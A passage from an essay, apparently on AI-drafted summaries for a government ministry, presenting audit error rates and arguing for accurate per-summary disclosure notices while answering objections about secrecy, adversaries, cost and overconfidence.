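| AI drafts with a serious error | 30 of 600 (5%) |
| Released summaries with a serious error | 12 of 600 (2%; 95% interval about 1% to 3.5%) |
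| Types of serious error after review | 7 omissions, 3 distortions, 2 fabrications |
| Effect of review | Analysts corrected 19 of the 30 faulty drafts and introduced a serious error into 1 correct draft |
| Planted errors caught by analysts | 33 of 50 (66%) |
| Files in the ministry's own language | 5 of 400 summaries had a serious error (1.3%) |
| Translated files | 7 of 200 summaries had a serious error (3.5%) |
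| Not measured | Whether the files themselves were true |
| Measured by | The ministry's audit office, which does not run the service |
| Valid until | The end of next quarter, or any change of model or prompt |

The ministry can give error rates for both drafts and released summaries only because it keeps the drafts. Police tools such as Draft One may delete the drafts they produce.

At a rate of 2%, about 240 of the quarter's 12,000 summaries would contain a serious error. The interval gives a range of roughly 120 to 420. The results for translated files are worse, but if both kinds of file were equally risky, chance alone would produce a split this uneven about one time in 15. The ministry should check more translated files before drawing a conclusion.

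The row on what the ministry didn't measure matters because an accurate summary can repeat a false report, such as a caller's invented explosion. Without that row, readers who see "2%" could take it as the chance that the news is false.

Officials won't read this table every morning, so each summary also needs a short notice, such as "AI wrote this summary from 14 documents. An analyst compared it with them. About 1 in 50 recent summaries contained a serious error." The notice must be accurate for that particular summary. For example, the second sentence has to change if the analyst was too busy to open the documents. Each statement in the summary should also link to the passage it is based on.

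### Objections to disclosure

Secrecy justifies withholding some error statements from the public, but not from a report's readers. An officer cleared to read intercepted messages can surely be told that AI summarised them and how often such summaries are wrong. An agency can classify the error statement at the same level as the summaries and give oversight committees the full version. An overall error rate reveals little about any source, though an entry such as "translated from the minister's private phone" could reveal a lot.

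A detailed account of a system's weaknesses can also help adversaries. If an army announced that its software missed 40% of vehicles under a certain kind of netting, its enemies would buy that netting. This is a strong objection to publishing a target-detection system's results by weather, terrain or camouflage, but a much weaker one to publishing the total number of serious errors in office summaries. In 1980, during the Cold War, the Senate published monthly counts of the possible missile threats NORAD had evaluated, without revealing how to evade its satellites.

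Checking 600 summaries also costs money. If each of the two checkers spends 15 minutes on a summary, the sample takes 300 hours a quarter, or a minute and a half for each of the 12,000 summaries released. A ministry can probably afford that. A small office that releases 1,000 summaries a quarter would need nearly as many checks for the same precision, or about 18 minutes per summary. It could combine a year's results or accept a wider interval, and use an AI judge to choose some summaries for extra checks.

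Measuring error rates takes more work whenever the model changes, because the rate for last spring's model may be a poor guide to this autumn's. The White House wants national security staff to get the most advanced models "without delay". An agency that can't measure a new model before release should tell readers that the model's error rate is unknown.

The hardest objection to answer is that a single figure can make readers too confident. The West Point cadets followed advice more often when researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and a notice that 98% of summaries are free of serious errors could have a similar effect. Yet the average is a poor guide to whether a report of something very rare is true. Suppose 4 of the ministry's 240 faulty summaries wrongly state that a ship is carrying nuclear components, and 2 correct summaries report real cases. Two thirds of the reports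 of nuclear cargo would then be false, although only 2% of all summaries contain a serious error.

Adding categories to the table wouldn't solve this, because six such reports are too few to give a reliable error rate. Someone should therefore check any summary that could lead to the use of force against the original documents before it goes out, whatever average error rate the statement gives.
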